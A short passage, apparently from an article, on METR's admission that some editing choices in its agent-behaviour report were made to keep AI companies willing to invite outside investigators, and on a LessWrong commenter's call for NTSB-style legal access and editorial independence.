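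METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and suggested that legislation could require this after serious incidents. Investigators with a legal right to the records wouldn't need to worry about being invited back.
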